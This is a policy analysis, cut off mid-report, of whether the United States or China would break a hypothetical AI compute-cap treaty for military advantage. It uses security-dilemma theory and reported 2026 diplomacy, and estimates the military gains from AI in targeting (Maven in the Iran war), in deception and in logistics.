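# Would a state break an AI treaty for military advantage? How to judge the incentive

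## What breaking an AI treaty means, and why security is a separate motive

In this report, an AI treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits how capable their artificial intelligence may become. It differs from a code of conduct, which is not binding, and from a rule on use, which governs what an army does with systems it already has. As of December 2026, no treaty limits the development of AI. Some company heads and legislators have called for slowing or pausing the most advanced work. A common reply is that a rival would carry on and end up with the stronger armed forces.

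Armies want AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA, the US state broadcaster, that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster and so act before its adversaries. A state that accepted limits on AI would give up some of that advantage, and it would have to trust or check that the other side was giving up as much. Whether it would then comply depends on its incentives, which have parts that can be estimated separately.

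### A working example and the ways to break it

Suppose two rival states, such as the United States and China, sign a treaty with two limits. The first is a cap on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Neither state may use more than an agreed amount to train a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general models of its time. The second is a pause in capability research, the work on algorithms, data and training methods that makes a model more able without extra chips. Each state may still run its existing models, sell them, and supply them to its armed forces.

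The example needs both limits because a state could still build stronger models under either one alone. It could use better training methods on the permitted chips if there were only a cap, or apply the methods it already knows on a much larger scale if there were only a pause. The cap is also easier for outsiders to check, because a large data centre uses a lot of power and a dozen researchers with a new idea do not.

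Defection means breaking these limits in secret, or leaving the treaty in order to exceed them. A state might secretly train a model above the cap in an undeclared data centre, or divide a large training run among several declared sites. A laboratory might also continue capability research and describe it as product testing. As long as the violation stays secret, the violator benefits from the other side's restraint and faces no penalty for exceeding the limits itself.

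A state can also leave a treaty openly. Arms treaties commonly let a party withdraw after some months' notice, so a state can give notice, wait, and then scale up without breaking a clause. This counts as defection when the purpose is to exceed the limits. That purpose can be hard to judge from outside, because a state may also leave after finding the other side cheating, and its departure would look much the same. A state that signs sincerely may still withdraw later. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a founding text on why states arm against one another, Jervis (1978) observed that even leaders who are committed to the existing order cannot bind their successors to it.

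A state can also prepare while staying just inside the treaty's limits. It can buy chips for permitted uses such as running existing models, build power stations beside its data centres, train models right up to the cap, and keep its research teams together on related work. None of this is defection, but it reduces the time needed for breakout, a defection fast enough to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. Jervis reasoned that a state would gladly give up the ability to defect if others did too, but has an interest in keeping it if they keep theirs. A cautious government that intends to comply might therefore make the same preparations as one that plans to cheat.

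The danger of each course to the compliant side depends largely on that side's response window, the time it has to detect a secret advance and answer it before losing its position. Withdrawal with notice gives a warning on the first day, while a secret violation uses up the window before anyone detects it. Preparation within the treaty's limits shortens the window whether the state later withdraws or cheats.

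### The security dilemma

The warehouses illustrate the security dilemma, a problem Jervis described in general terms. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so cooperation that serves a state well when others reciprocate can end in disaster when they do not. States therefore look after their own safety, and many of the steps they take make other states less safe. They seldom have an option like bars on a window, which protect a householder without threatening the neighbors.

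In one of Jervis's main examples, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy that size could also raid any coast, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so it threatened every state with a coast, trade or colonies, whatever the British government intended. When Germany began building its own fleet before the First World War, British ministers saw it as a weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis thought they were half right, but that they tended to overlook that German trade and colonies had long been vulnerable to the British fleet.

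W. G. Nicholson made the same oversight in a British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quoted. Nicholson was considering whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build. He wrote that a British railway would bring Britain a considerable defensive advantage, and a Russian railway would bring Russia a considerable offensive one. If both built, the effects would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. He concluded in favour of building. Jervis pointed out that Nicholson never considered the case in which neither side built, and that this omission strongly biased the result. An adviser who ranks the options by what happens if the rival goes ahead can make the same omission with an AI treaty, whose purpose is mutual restraint.

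Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends mostly on how much a state suffers when it cooperates and the other side does not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait, and need not react to every ambiguous sign. The Channel protected Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, so it could tolerate upheavals on the Continent and stop an aggressor once its aims were clear. Austria had strong neighbours and could not wait, so it claimed a right to intervene in their affairs, which threatened them. On this account, the best arrangement is one in which a state loses little if its partner cheats, but both lose a lot over the long run if the agreement collapses.

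Military technology matters too. Jervis asked whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. Where defence has the advantage and the weapons can be told apart, states can protect themselves without alarming others. Frontier models are hard to classify as offensive or defensive because they are general tools. A model that can find flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's, and an inspector looking at the chips could not tell which use the owner intended. Whether these models favour attack or defence is less clear, and depends on the kind of operation.

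Leaders also act on the vulnerability they feel, which may not match their real situation. Jervis quoted a 1949 US Senate exchange in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a would-be aggressor had any reason to fear the NATO treaty. Someone who reasons this way will take a rival's protest as proof of bad intent. British governments of the 1930s made the opposite mistake. They believed Germany had limited grievances and, anxious not to provoke it, treated an aggressor as though it were merely insecure.

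That second mistake shows where the theory stops applying. Two decades after Jervis's article, the political scientist Charles Glaser stressed in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that it explains how states with fundamentally compatible goals still end up in competition and at war. It does not cover a state that wants to dominate its rival and would use a treaty to hide that aim. No reassurance would remove such a state's incentive to defect, and from outside it can be hard to distinguish from a frightened state.

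### How a security motive differs from an economic one

A state might also break the treaty for money, exceeding the cap to gain the revenue, growth and tax receipts that advanced AI could bring. States have broken fisheries and trade agreements for similar reasons. The security motive deserves separate treatment because it requires different remedies.

Part of the difference is that security depends on relative position. A country whose economy grows is richer whether or not its neighbour's economy grows too. Military strength matters only in comparison with another country's, which is why two railways to Seistan would have left both empires where they started. This favours treaties, because if both sides keep to the cap and each can be sure of it, neither loses security relative to the other, although both give up economic gains. It also makes the starting positions contentious. Salib (2026),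 in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that Beijing will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Although a state can be comfortable in second place commercially, being second militarily leaves it exposed to whatever the leader later demands.

Losses of security may also be irreversible. A firm or country that falls behind in one market can usually catch up or move to another. A state that trusts a cheat on security can, Jervis wrote, ultimately lose its sovereignty. He added that when attack has the advantage, even a large and rich state cannot rely on its economy, because the war may be over before its factories have supplied the army. Most advantages would be far too small to cause that loss. It would be final only if the rival gained a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose terms even on a nuclear-armed state. But a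 government cannot know beforehand which kind of advantage it faces, and it gives the worst case heavy weight in its planning.

Money is therefore poor compensation for a loss of security. Jervis described a scheme from the 1970s that would have guaranteed white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He argued that the guarantee would make them more likely to stay, since nobody would need to rush to leave. Compensation could work there because they feared losing property, but a state that has lost its independence has no similar claim it could enforce. Paying a state in advance carries a different risk, because, as Jervis noted, the benefits may strengthen the recipient until it becomes a greater menace. Trade also has a weak record as a restraint on war. Norman Angell, a British writer, thought before 1914 that economic ties had made a great war impossible,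 and the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the two went to war in 1941. Jervis concluded from such cases that for large and diverse economies the gains from trade are rarely, if ever, enough to prevent war.

The last difference is that fear can produce a security motive without any wish to gain. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents believed the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates held that catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. Their argument did not depend on the United States wanting to use the bomb for anything. A government in the working example could reason the same way about an undeclared data centre. It would prefer that neither side had one, but it builds one because it cannot rule out that the other side already has. Wagman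 (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, concluded that restraint is rational only when each side is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained.

The two motives overlap a good deal in practice. One data centre can serve both a bank and an air force, and taxes on the bank help pay for the air force. States have long sought wealth to make themselves more secure. Jervis attributed Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia partly to its need for supplies that would keep flowing in wartime. States also seek security for economic reasons. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, defended American insistence on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific by calling the region "the most important market area in the world", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).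 Domestic interests make the motives even harder to separate, since a company that sells models to the armed forces profits when ministers feel threatened.

One way to separate the motives is to ask which offer would persuade a government to comply. If payment or market access would keep it within the cap even if it were unsure what its rival was doing, its motive is mainly economic. If it would comply without payment once it could see that its rival was complying, its motive is fear. If neither offer would work, it probably wants the advantage for its own sake. The test is rough, and governments have good reason to hide their motives when bargaining.

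### The position at the end of 2026

The United States and China have no agreement in force that resembles the working example. The nearest thing to a military agreement on AI is an understanding that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping reportedly reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disclosed it in a television interview the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that humans should always take part in military decisions involving "SI", and that such systems should not act autonomously in major military actions. SI, or "super intelligence", has been the Trump administration's official term for AI since September.

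The evidence for the understanding is thin. VOA reported that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but military use is not mentioned. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It is also unclear what would count as human involvement. The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asked whether a person could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. In an earlier, narrower agreement in November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons.

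Bessent was also careful to separate the understanding from the competition over the technology itself. He said that the pledge on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times, quotes him as saying "We must stay ahead." The separation is logically sound, because a rule about who gives the order to fire does not limit how large or capable a model a state may train. The Shenzhen understanding therefore offers little evidence on whether either government would accept a cap on compute, or keep to one.

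When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "SI". An incident channel could help a state ask about a suspicious data centre, but it would not oblige any state to shut one down.

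The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agreed to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor, and give a board committee oversight of all this. The commitments are voluntary, and according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) the text contains no penalties or means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no limit on capability and includes no other state.

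The United States and China had earlier declined a much milder commitment. In February 2026 the third conference on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in La Coruña, Spain, put forward a non-binding declaration on human oversight, risk assessment and testing of military AI. Neither country signed, nor did more than half of the states that attended, according to Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*, a summary of an article by the legal scholar Mark Tsagas. The Dutch defence minister explained the reluctance as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Refusing to sign even a non-binding text suggests a strong fear of losing advantage, but a government may also refuse because it dislikes multilateral rule-making in general. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of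 globalist regulation" of AI.

American leaders speak about AI largely in terms of relative position. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump wrote in September, in a post quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned the same month that hurried regulation would lose the race to China and endanger every American. IANS' *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Trump said at the signing of the accord that there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. Trump also makes an economic argument. Frudd reported that Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

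Chinese leaders speak more readily of danger and of common rules. Xi warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control" of AI and has repeatedly called for it to stay under human control. But Beijing is no more willing than Washington to slow development. Leia Wang, a Carnegie Endowment scholar, told CBS News that the Chinese government has rejected calls to do so because it sees them as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. This suspicion has some basis. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for slowing the pace of AI, he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible. China's Foreign Ministry answered that "narratives of threat" disrupt the global governance of AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global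 Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The latest statements, from early December, are softer in tone, but the substance is the same. Colby said on 1 December that the United States seeks strategic stability and is not "pursuing the strangulation of China", but it still insists on a favourable balance of power. The Korea Times also reported that the two countries' militaries were working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, but that progress was slow. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

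Public statements of this sort are weak evidence of what a government would do under a treaty, since leaders aim them at voters and at the other side's negotiators. But they fit the pattern Jervis described. Each government presents its own progress as protection and treats the other's as a threat, and each suspects that a proposal to slow down is meant to lock in the current ranking. Whether that suspicion would lead a government to break a signed treaty depends on what it would gain or lose by doing so.

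The first step is therefore to estimate the military gain separately for intelligence and logistics, for autonomous weapons, and for cyber operations, and then to judge whether the combined gain would be decisive. The next steps are to estimate the odds that a violation would be detected in time, work out whether violating the treaty would leave the state better off, and consider how that answer changes as AI becomes more decisive in war. The last steps are to check the result against past arms agreements and find the treaty terms that would change it.

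## Estimating the gain in intelligence, targeting and logistics

The treaty in the working example leaves existing models in military use, so the gain from breaking the cap is the difference between what a state's forces could do with a model above the cap and what they could do with the best permitted one. Most of the public evidence concerns the improvement that AI of any kind has brought, and an estimate has to separate that from the gain from exceeding the cap.

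This section covers intelligence and logistics together because in both fields AI improves the forces a state already has, without a new weapon. The software also looks much like civilian software. City traffic planners could use a program that picks out vehicles in satellite pictures, and software that predicts when an engine part will fail is useful to airlines as well as air forces.

### From sensor data to a strike

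Planning a strike starts with data from satellites, drones, radar and radio intercepts. Analysts interpret the data, then staff officers nominate targets and match each one with an aircraft or missile that could reach it. A commander approves or refuses the strike. Afterwards, analysts study new images to assess the damage and decide whether to recommend another strike.

Intelligence agencies have long collected more material than their analysts can examine. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar. Its chief technology officer estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's imagery. Computer vision, software trained to recognise objects in pictures, removes much of this workload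 by marking possible vehicles or launchers for a person to check. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from RUSI, a defence institute in London, dates the first American attempt to bring AI into this work to nearly a decade ago, well before armies had language models.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staffs used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. If his rough figures are right, software that did all the assembling would let the same people do about 33 times as much analysis. Such software mostly has to connect databases and draw a shared map. Building it takes patience and money but doesn't require a frontier model.

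Large language models are general systems trained mainly on text. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the US geospatial intelligence agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that they can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from computer vision. They can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and draft possible courses of action. In the war with Iran, Anthropic's model Claude suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post account quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that the system can read damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes.

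A frontier model therefore speeds up analysis, target nomination and damage assessment. It does not shorten a missile's flight time, and the commander's approval is slow partly on purpose. In *Fighting with Data*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) expects staffs to spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging how uncertain it is. The main limit on speed is then how quickly people can decide whether the model's suggestion is right.

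### Maven in the war with Iran

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. It puts feeds from many sensors on one map. CSIS reports that the US command for the Middle East connected 179 data sources to it in 2024. A user can select an object that the software has flagged, compare the time, distance and fuel involved for each aircraft or missile that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

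American forces used the Maven Smart System heavily in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. CSIS credits Maven with helping them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. A Pentagon official said the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

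Other figures for the system's output come from the Middle East news site Al-Monitor (2026), the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, and Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. These figures measure different things, and most originate with people who built, bought or ran the system.

| Figure | What it counts | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck in Iran | The White House, in Klare |
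| 300 to 500 a day, after three weeks | Targets struck in Iran | CSIS, in Al-Monitor |
| 1,000 an hour | Targeting recommendations Maven can generate | The director of the US geospatial intelligence agency, in Tom's Hardware |
| From under 100 to 5,000 a day | Targets processed, before AI and after language models | The Washington Post, in Rudaw |
| About 20 people instead of more than 2,000 | Staff of a targeting cell with equal performance | An assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in CSIS |
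| One person in two weeks instead of 50 to 100 analysts in six months | Labour to prepare 1,000 targets | Palantir's chief technology officer, in Rudaw |

*The First AI-Driven War?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises a television interview in which the Palantir officer, Shyam Sankar, also called the war the first large combat operation really driven by AI. Sankar has a commercial interest in promoting the technology. His comparison with the 2003 invasion of Iraq implies that it cut the labour needed by a factor of 650 to 1,300, while the Army exercises imply a factor of 100. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on Maven's performance when Al-Monitor asked in April.

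Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, a third of the first day's count. A system that really can produce 1,000 recommendations an hour would produce 24,000 a day, about seventy times the average number struck each day. Many of those recommendations would repeat earlier ones, and officers would reject others, but a shortage of suggested targets still seems unlikely to have held the campaign back after its first days. Aircraft, munitions, human review and the number of worthwhile targets left in Iran are more plausible limits, and a better model would do little to ease most of them.

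The 20-person cell, the most striking result in the table, comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. Palantir did not announce the partnership that brought Claude, the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, until November 2024, so most of that saving in staff must have come from computer vision and from putting the data in one place. An anonymous official at the geospatial agency told Manson that computer vision made targeting roughly ten times faster and language models made it roughly five times faster again, an estimate CSIS repeats. The combined fiftyfold gain fits the rise the Washington Post reported, from under 100 targets a day to 5,000, though the two figures may come from the same people.

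The treaty would leave all of that fiftyfold gain in place, so a violator would gain only what a stronger model adds. That addition is limited because faster staff work doesn't shorten the other steps in a strike. Suppose, for illustration, that a strike takes ten hours from first detection, with eight spent on staff work and two on the commander's decision and the weapon's flight. Making the staff work ten times faster cuts the total to 2.8 hours, and a further fivefold gain cuts it to about 2.2. If a secret model above the cap made the staff work another five times faster, it would save less than eight minutes.

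If the violator also lets software make the decision, it might save most of the remaining two hours. But a state could give a permitted model that authority today, and armies hold back because they doubt its judgement. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes, which could lead a government to want one. However, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warns that engineers cannot inspect a large neural network and predict how it will behave, especially amid the deception and rapid change of war. Training a larger network does not remove that problem.

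Besides working faster, a much better model might link preparations for an attack that no analyst would have connected, or judge a rival's intentions more accurately than existing models do. No published figure from the Iran war measures these benefits. Daniels concluded in *The "AI RMA"*, a prize-winning paper on whether AI will transform warfare, that in the near term AI is more likely to complete an older change, the linking of sensors to precision weapons, than to start a new one. Maven fits that description well. A state without an equivalent system would gain more from building one, which the treaty allows, than from training a forbidden model to run in it.

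That state could well be China. RAND (2026), a US research organisation, studied Chinese military publications up to mid-2025 and found that the armed forces regard integrating AI as central to "intelligentization", a top priority for Xi. The aim is to match or surpass the American military by mid-century. Much of that programme could proceed under a cap on AI training.

### What is known about mistakes

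Strike counts include strikes made by mistake. The White House maintained that all 13,000 targets in Iran were legitimate, while The New York Times and other outlets documented the destruction of civilian buildings. In the worst known case, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab on the first day and killed over 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school long before. Klare says it is unclear whether AI played a part. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was probably not to blame and spoke of human error.

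Either way, Minab shows that if the map is wrong, faster software will lead to the wrong building sooner, and only a careful check by someone with newer information will stop it. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers presumably shared the approvals, and planners had probably prepared part of the list before the war, but that pace leaves little time to question a target. Researchers call the tendency to accept what a machine proposes automation bias.

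Evidence from Maven's early years is no more reassuring. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's computer vision spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends killed beside him were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection gave the commander no information about who was in it.

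Shabibi also examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found that civilian harm rose afterwards. His companion article for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, disputes the claim that the software made targeting more accurate. The investigation cannot show that AI caused the rise, because the number of strikes Maven assisted remains secret and other parts of the campaign may have changed at the same time. It also covers computer vision that predates the language models. Even so, it weakens any assumption that faster targeting is also more precise.

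A general error rate would help, but none of the published numbers can be used. The Tom's Hardware passage reposted by SoylentNews attributes a 25 per cent figure to CSIS for the way errors spread through AI-assisted targeting "under variable conditions", but doesn't explain what the researchers counted. The same passage reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon office that tests weapons, which will make a good figure harder to get. Meanwhile, the geospatial agency's director said in March that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June.

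All this lowers the gain a government can expect from defecting and makes that gain less certain. Striking the wrong targets wastes munitions that may be scarce and loses support at home and among allies. But a government that believes its own strike counts may not see this, and its temptation to defect depends on what it believes.

### If thinking were no longer scarce

Iran could not contest the sky for long or field AI on the American scale, so the campaign is weak evidence about a war between equals. The most systematic attempt to assess how AI would affect such a war is a RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026). It divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.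 The sections on autonomous weapons and cyber operations cover the first and last of these.

The report examines what happens to warfare once AI has removed human brainpower as a bottleneck, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*. No existing system comes close to that. The assumption is still useful for judging a treaty, because under it the violator gains about as much as a secret model could ever deliver. Breaking the cap would not remove any limit that remains even then.

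#### Hiding against finding

Heitzenrater and colleagues think AI may increase the fog of war, because the side that is hiding has AI too. Unlimited intelligence could let the searching side examine every image and intercept at once, but the hiding side could use what they call "fog of war machines", systems that plan deception. Such a system would steer swarms of physical and electronic decoys, move troops while no satellite was overhead, generate false radio traffic, and occasionally reveal real forces to confuse the enemy further. Military deception has traditionally depended on a few gifted amateurs, but software could run it continuously.

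Suppose a state hides 20 missile launchers among 400 decoys. The searcher's software recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 5 per cent of the decoys for launchers. It reports 19 real targets and 20 false ones, so more than half of the missiles fired at them would be wasted. A better model that misidentifies only 1 per cent of the decoys would report four false targets. But if the other side then puts out 2,000 decoys, the better model would also report 20 false targets. These numbers are invented and real decoys differ in quality, but the example shows that the outcome depends on the price of a decoy relative to a missile, as well as on who has the better model.

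An earlier article in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, explained why the searcher cannot simply train software to recognise fakes. The software would need many genuine examples for comparison, and a careful opponent will keep those scarce. The opponent can even add the telltale flaws of a fake to its real signals, so that the searcher dismisses them.

Heitzenrater and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Combining many sensor readings into one coherent picture is what computer scientists call an NP-hard problem. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time as the number of readings grows, so no amount of processing power guarantees an answer in time to use it. This argument is weaker than it may sound, because computers routinely find good approximate solutions to NP-hard problems, and a searcher may need no more than that. Their other, stronger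 point is that no intelligence, however great, can analyse information it does not have.

Claims that forces can no longer hide in battle have a poor record. *The Illusion of Transparency*, an essay on data and intelligence in battle, notes that the Italian air theorist Giulio Douhet predicted the end of hiding more than a century ago, and argues that widespread drone use in Ukraine has not made hiding impossible either.

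None of this shows what happens when only one side has the better model, which is what a defector hopes for. The defector could use its stronger model both to find the other side's forces and to hide its own. The compliant side could still plan decoys with permitted models, and inflatable launchers need no AI at all. But an edge in reasoning might matter most in this part of intelligence work, because each side is trying to outthink an opponent that adapts. The stakes are highest when the hidden forces are nuclear, a case that belongs with the question of decisive advantage.

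#### Centralised against decentralised command

AI might also change who gives the orders. Commanders who can see the whole battlefield and decide quickly may be tempted to direct every unit themselves. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) reported that experts had warned against this, pointing to Ukraine, where large command posts have become targets. The alternative is mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and subordinates on the spot choose how to reach it. US Army doctrine, quoted in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, says this approach "empowers subordinate decision making".

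Heitzenrater and colleagues expect mission command to survive even if machine intelligence is unlimited. Front-line units and headquarters each know things the other does not. AI makes both smarter but does not close that gap, particularly when an enemy is jamming communications between them. So a state that broke the treaty could not win simply by putting one highly capable model in charge of its whole army.

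Units that may lose contact also need software that runs locally. A senior official told Harper's conference audience in September that the Pentagon wants computers in containers close to the fighting. A container holds far less hardware than a data centre, so the models it runs will tend to be smaller than frontier models. A large forbidden model could still help indirectly, since developers can use its answers to train a smaller one.

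Planning is a more promising use for a forbidden model. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) discusses COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts several courses of action for a staff to compare. A stronger model might draft better plans, or test them against a more cunning imagined enemy, but nobody can know how much it would help until the plans are used in a war. According to ScienceBlog's account of the RAND report, the advantage may go to the side that reorganises its forces best, regardless of which side has the best algorithm. That should discourage a state from breaking the treaty to get a better model.

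### Logistics

The Iran campaign also showed how quickly successful targeting creates supply problems. Stanley told the September conference that the Pentagon had repeatedly underestimated how long its wars would last. He asked whether its supply chains could sustain a pace of 13,000 strikes in 38 days for months or years.

AI can help with logistics in four main ways. Demand forecasting estimates the fuel, ammunition and spare parts each unit will need, based on past use and planned operations. Predictive maintenance uses readings such as vibration, temperature and metal particles in the oil to estimate which part is about to fail, so that mechanics can replace it during a planned stop. Routing assigns loads to ships, trucks and aircraft, and produces a new plan when an attack closes a port. Production planning uses expected losses to work out what must be ordered from factories months beforehand.

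Armies care about maintenance because it can let them fly more aircraft without building any. If a state has 400 aircraft and 60 per cent are fit to fly on an average day, it can use 240. If better maintenance raises the share to 75 per cent, it can use 300, a gain of 60. At the old rate, it would need to own 500 aircraft to have 300 fit to fly, 100 more than it has.

The figures of 60 and 75 per cent are illustrative, and the improvement between them is large. An aircraft that flies for 12 days on average and then spends 8 days in repair is available 60 per cent of the time. To reach 75 per cent, the repair time must fall by half, to 4 days. Forecasting could achieve that only if mechanics spend much of those 8 days waiting for parts or looking for the fault. It will help less if they spend that time on the repair itself. A smaller improvement of 5 percentage points would make 20 more aircraft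 available. Software that predicts too many failures can reduce availability, because it grounds healthy aircraft and uses up spare parts.

The proper test of the 15-point rise would be measured results, but Stanley's recent account for the Pentagon, in Harper's report, gives no figures for availability or repair time saved. Stanley said the department is very good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its logistics data with procurement and with suppliers further up the supply chain, which it needs to do to prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days. The evidence for a military gain is therefore much weaker in logistics than in targeting, though the potential may be just as large.

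Little of that potential depends on a frontier model. Forecasting and routing rely on statistics and mathematical optimization, which businesses used long before language models existed. Predictive maintenance needs good sensors and years of repair records for the particular engine. Language models can read mechanics' handwritten notes or write code to join two incompatible databases. That may well be what Stanley's department needs most, but existing models already do such work.

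The aircraft example gives a rough size for the remainder. Suppose permitted tools have already cut repair time from 8 days to 4, and a secret model above the cap saves another half-day. Availability rises from 75 to about 77 per cent, and the fleet gains some ten aircraft. Only those ten count as a gain from breaking the treaty, because the state could have had the 60 from permitted tools while complying. The half-day is a guess. A more general model might save more time in a war, when old records stop being a good guide to what will break or run out, but nobody has tested this on any scale.

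The limits on production are mostly physical. A better schedule can stop a missile factory from running out of one component while another piles up, but it cannot supply rocket fuel or trained welders. A frontier model could raise output in the long run by helping to design better machinery, but that gain would take years to reach the front, and the other side might have noticed by then.

### Gains that depend on wide use

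Any benefit in these fields also arrives slowly. Project Maven began in 2017, and nine years later the Pentagon was still connecting it to the rest of the armed forces. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Steckler (2026) uses the example of autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks that keep the American military from changing as quickly as it wants. Even replacing one model with another is difficult. When the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said he could not easily start using a few other models because fitting each one into classified systems takes a lot of work.

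A secret model would have to go through the same process while staying secret. Maven is valuable because so many people use it. If a state gave a forbidden model to 100,000 soldiers and officials, it would be trusting every one of them not to talk. Limiting the model to a few dozen planners would forgo most of the benefit in logistics and routine analysis. Small teams could still use it for deception, judging a rival's intentions and planning a campaign, where a few people with a better model might make a difference.

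The shortage of secure computing complicates this. The Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, and in September it was asking Congress to fund its own under a programme called AI Arsenal. Under the treaty a state could build such centres to run permitted models, and its forces would gain a good deal from them. But the centres would also be closed military sites full of advanced chips, and a rival could not easily tell whether a training run was under way inside.

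## Estimating the gain in autonomous weapons

Drone software can be installed at the factory, so the soldiers who launch a drone don't need to know how its software was trained. A state with a secret model above the cap could therefore spread the model's benefits through its drones with less risk of a leak than through a system like Maven, which thousands of people log in to. That makes autonomous weapons look like one of the better ways to gain from breaking the treaty. The size of the gain depends on how much of a drone's value in battle comes from a frontier model rather than from things the treaty doesn't restrict.

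### What autonomy adds to a drone

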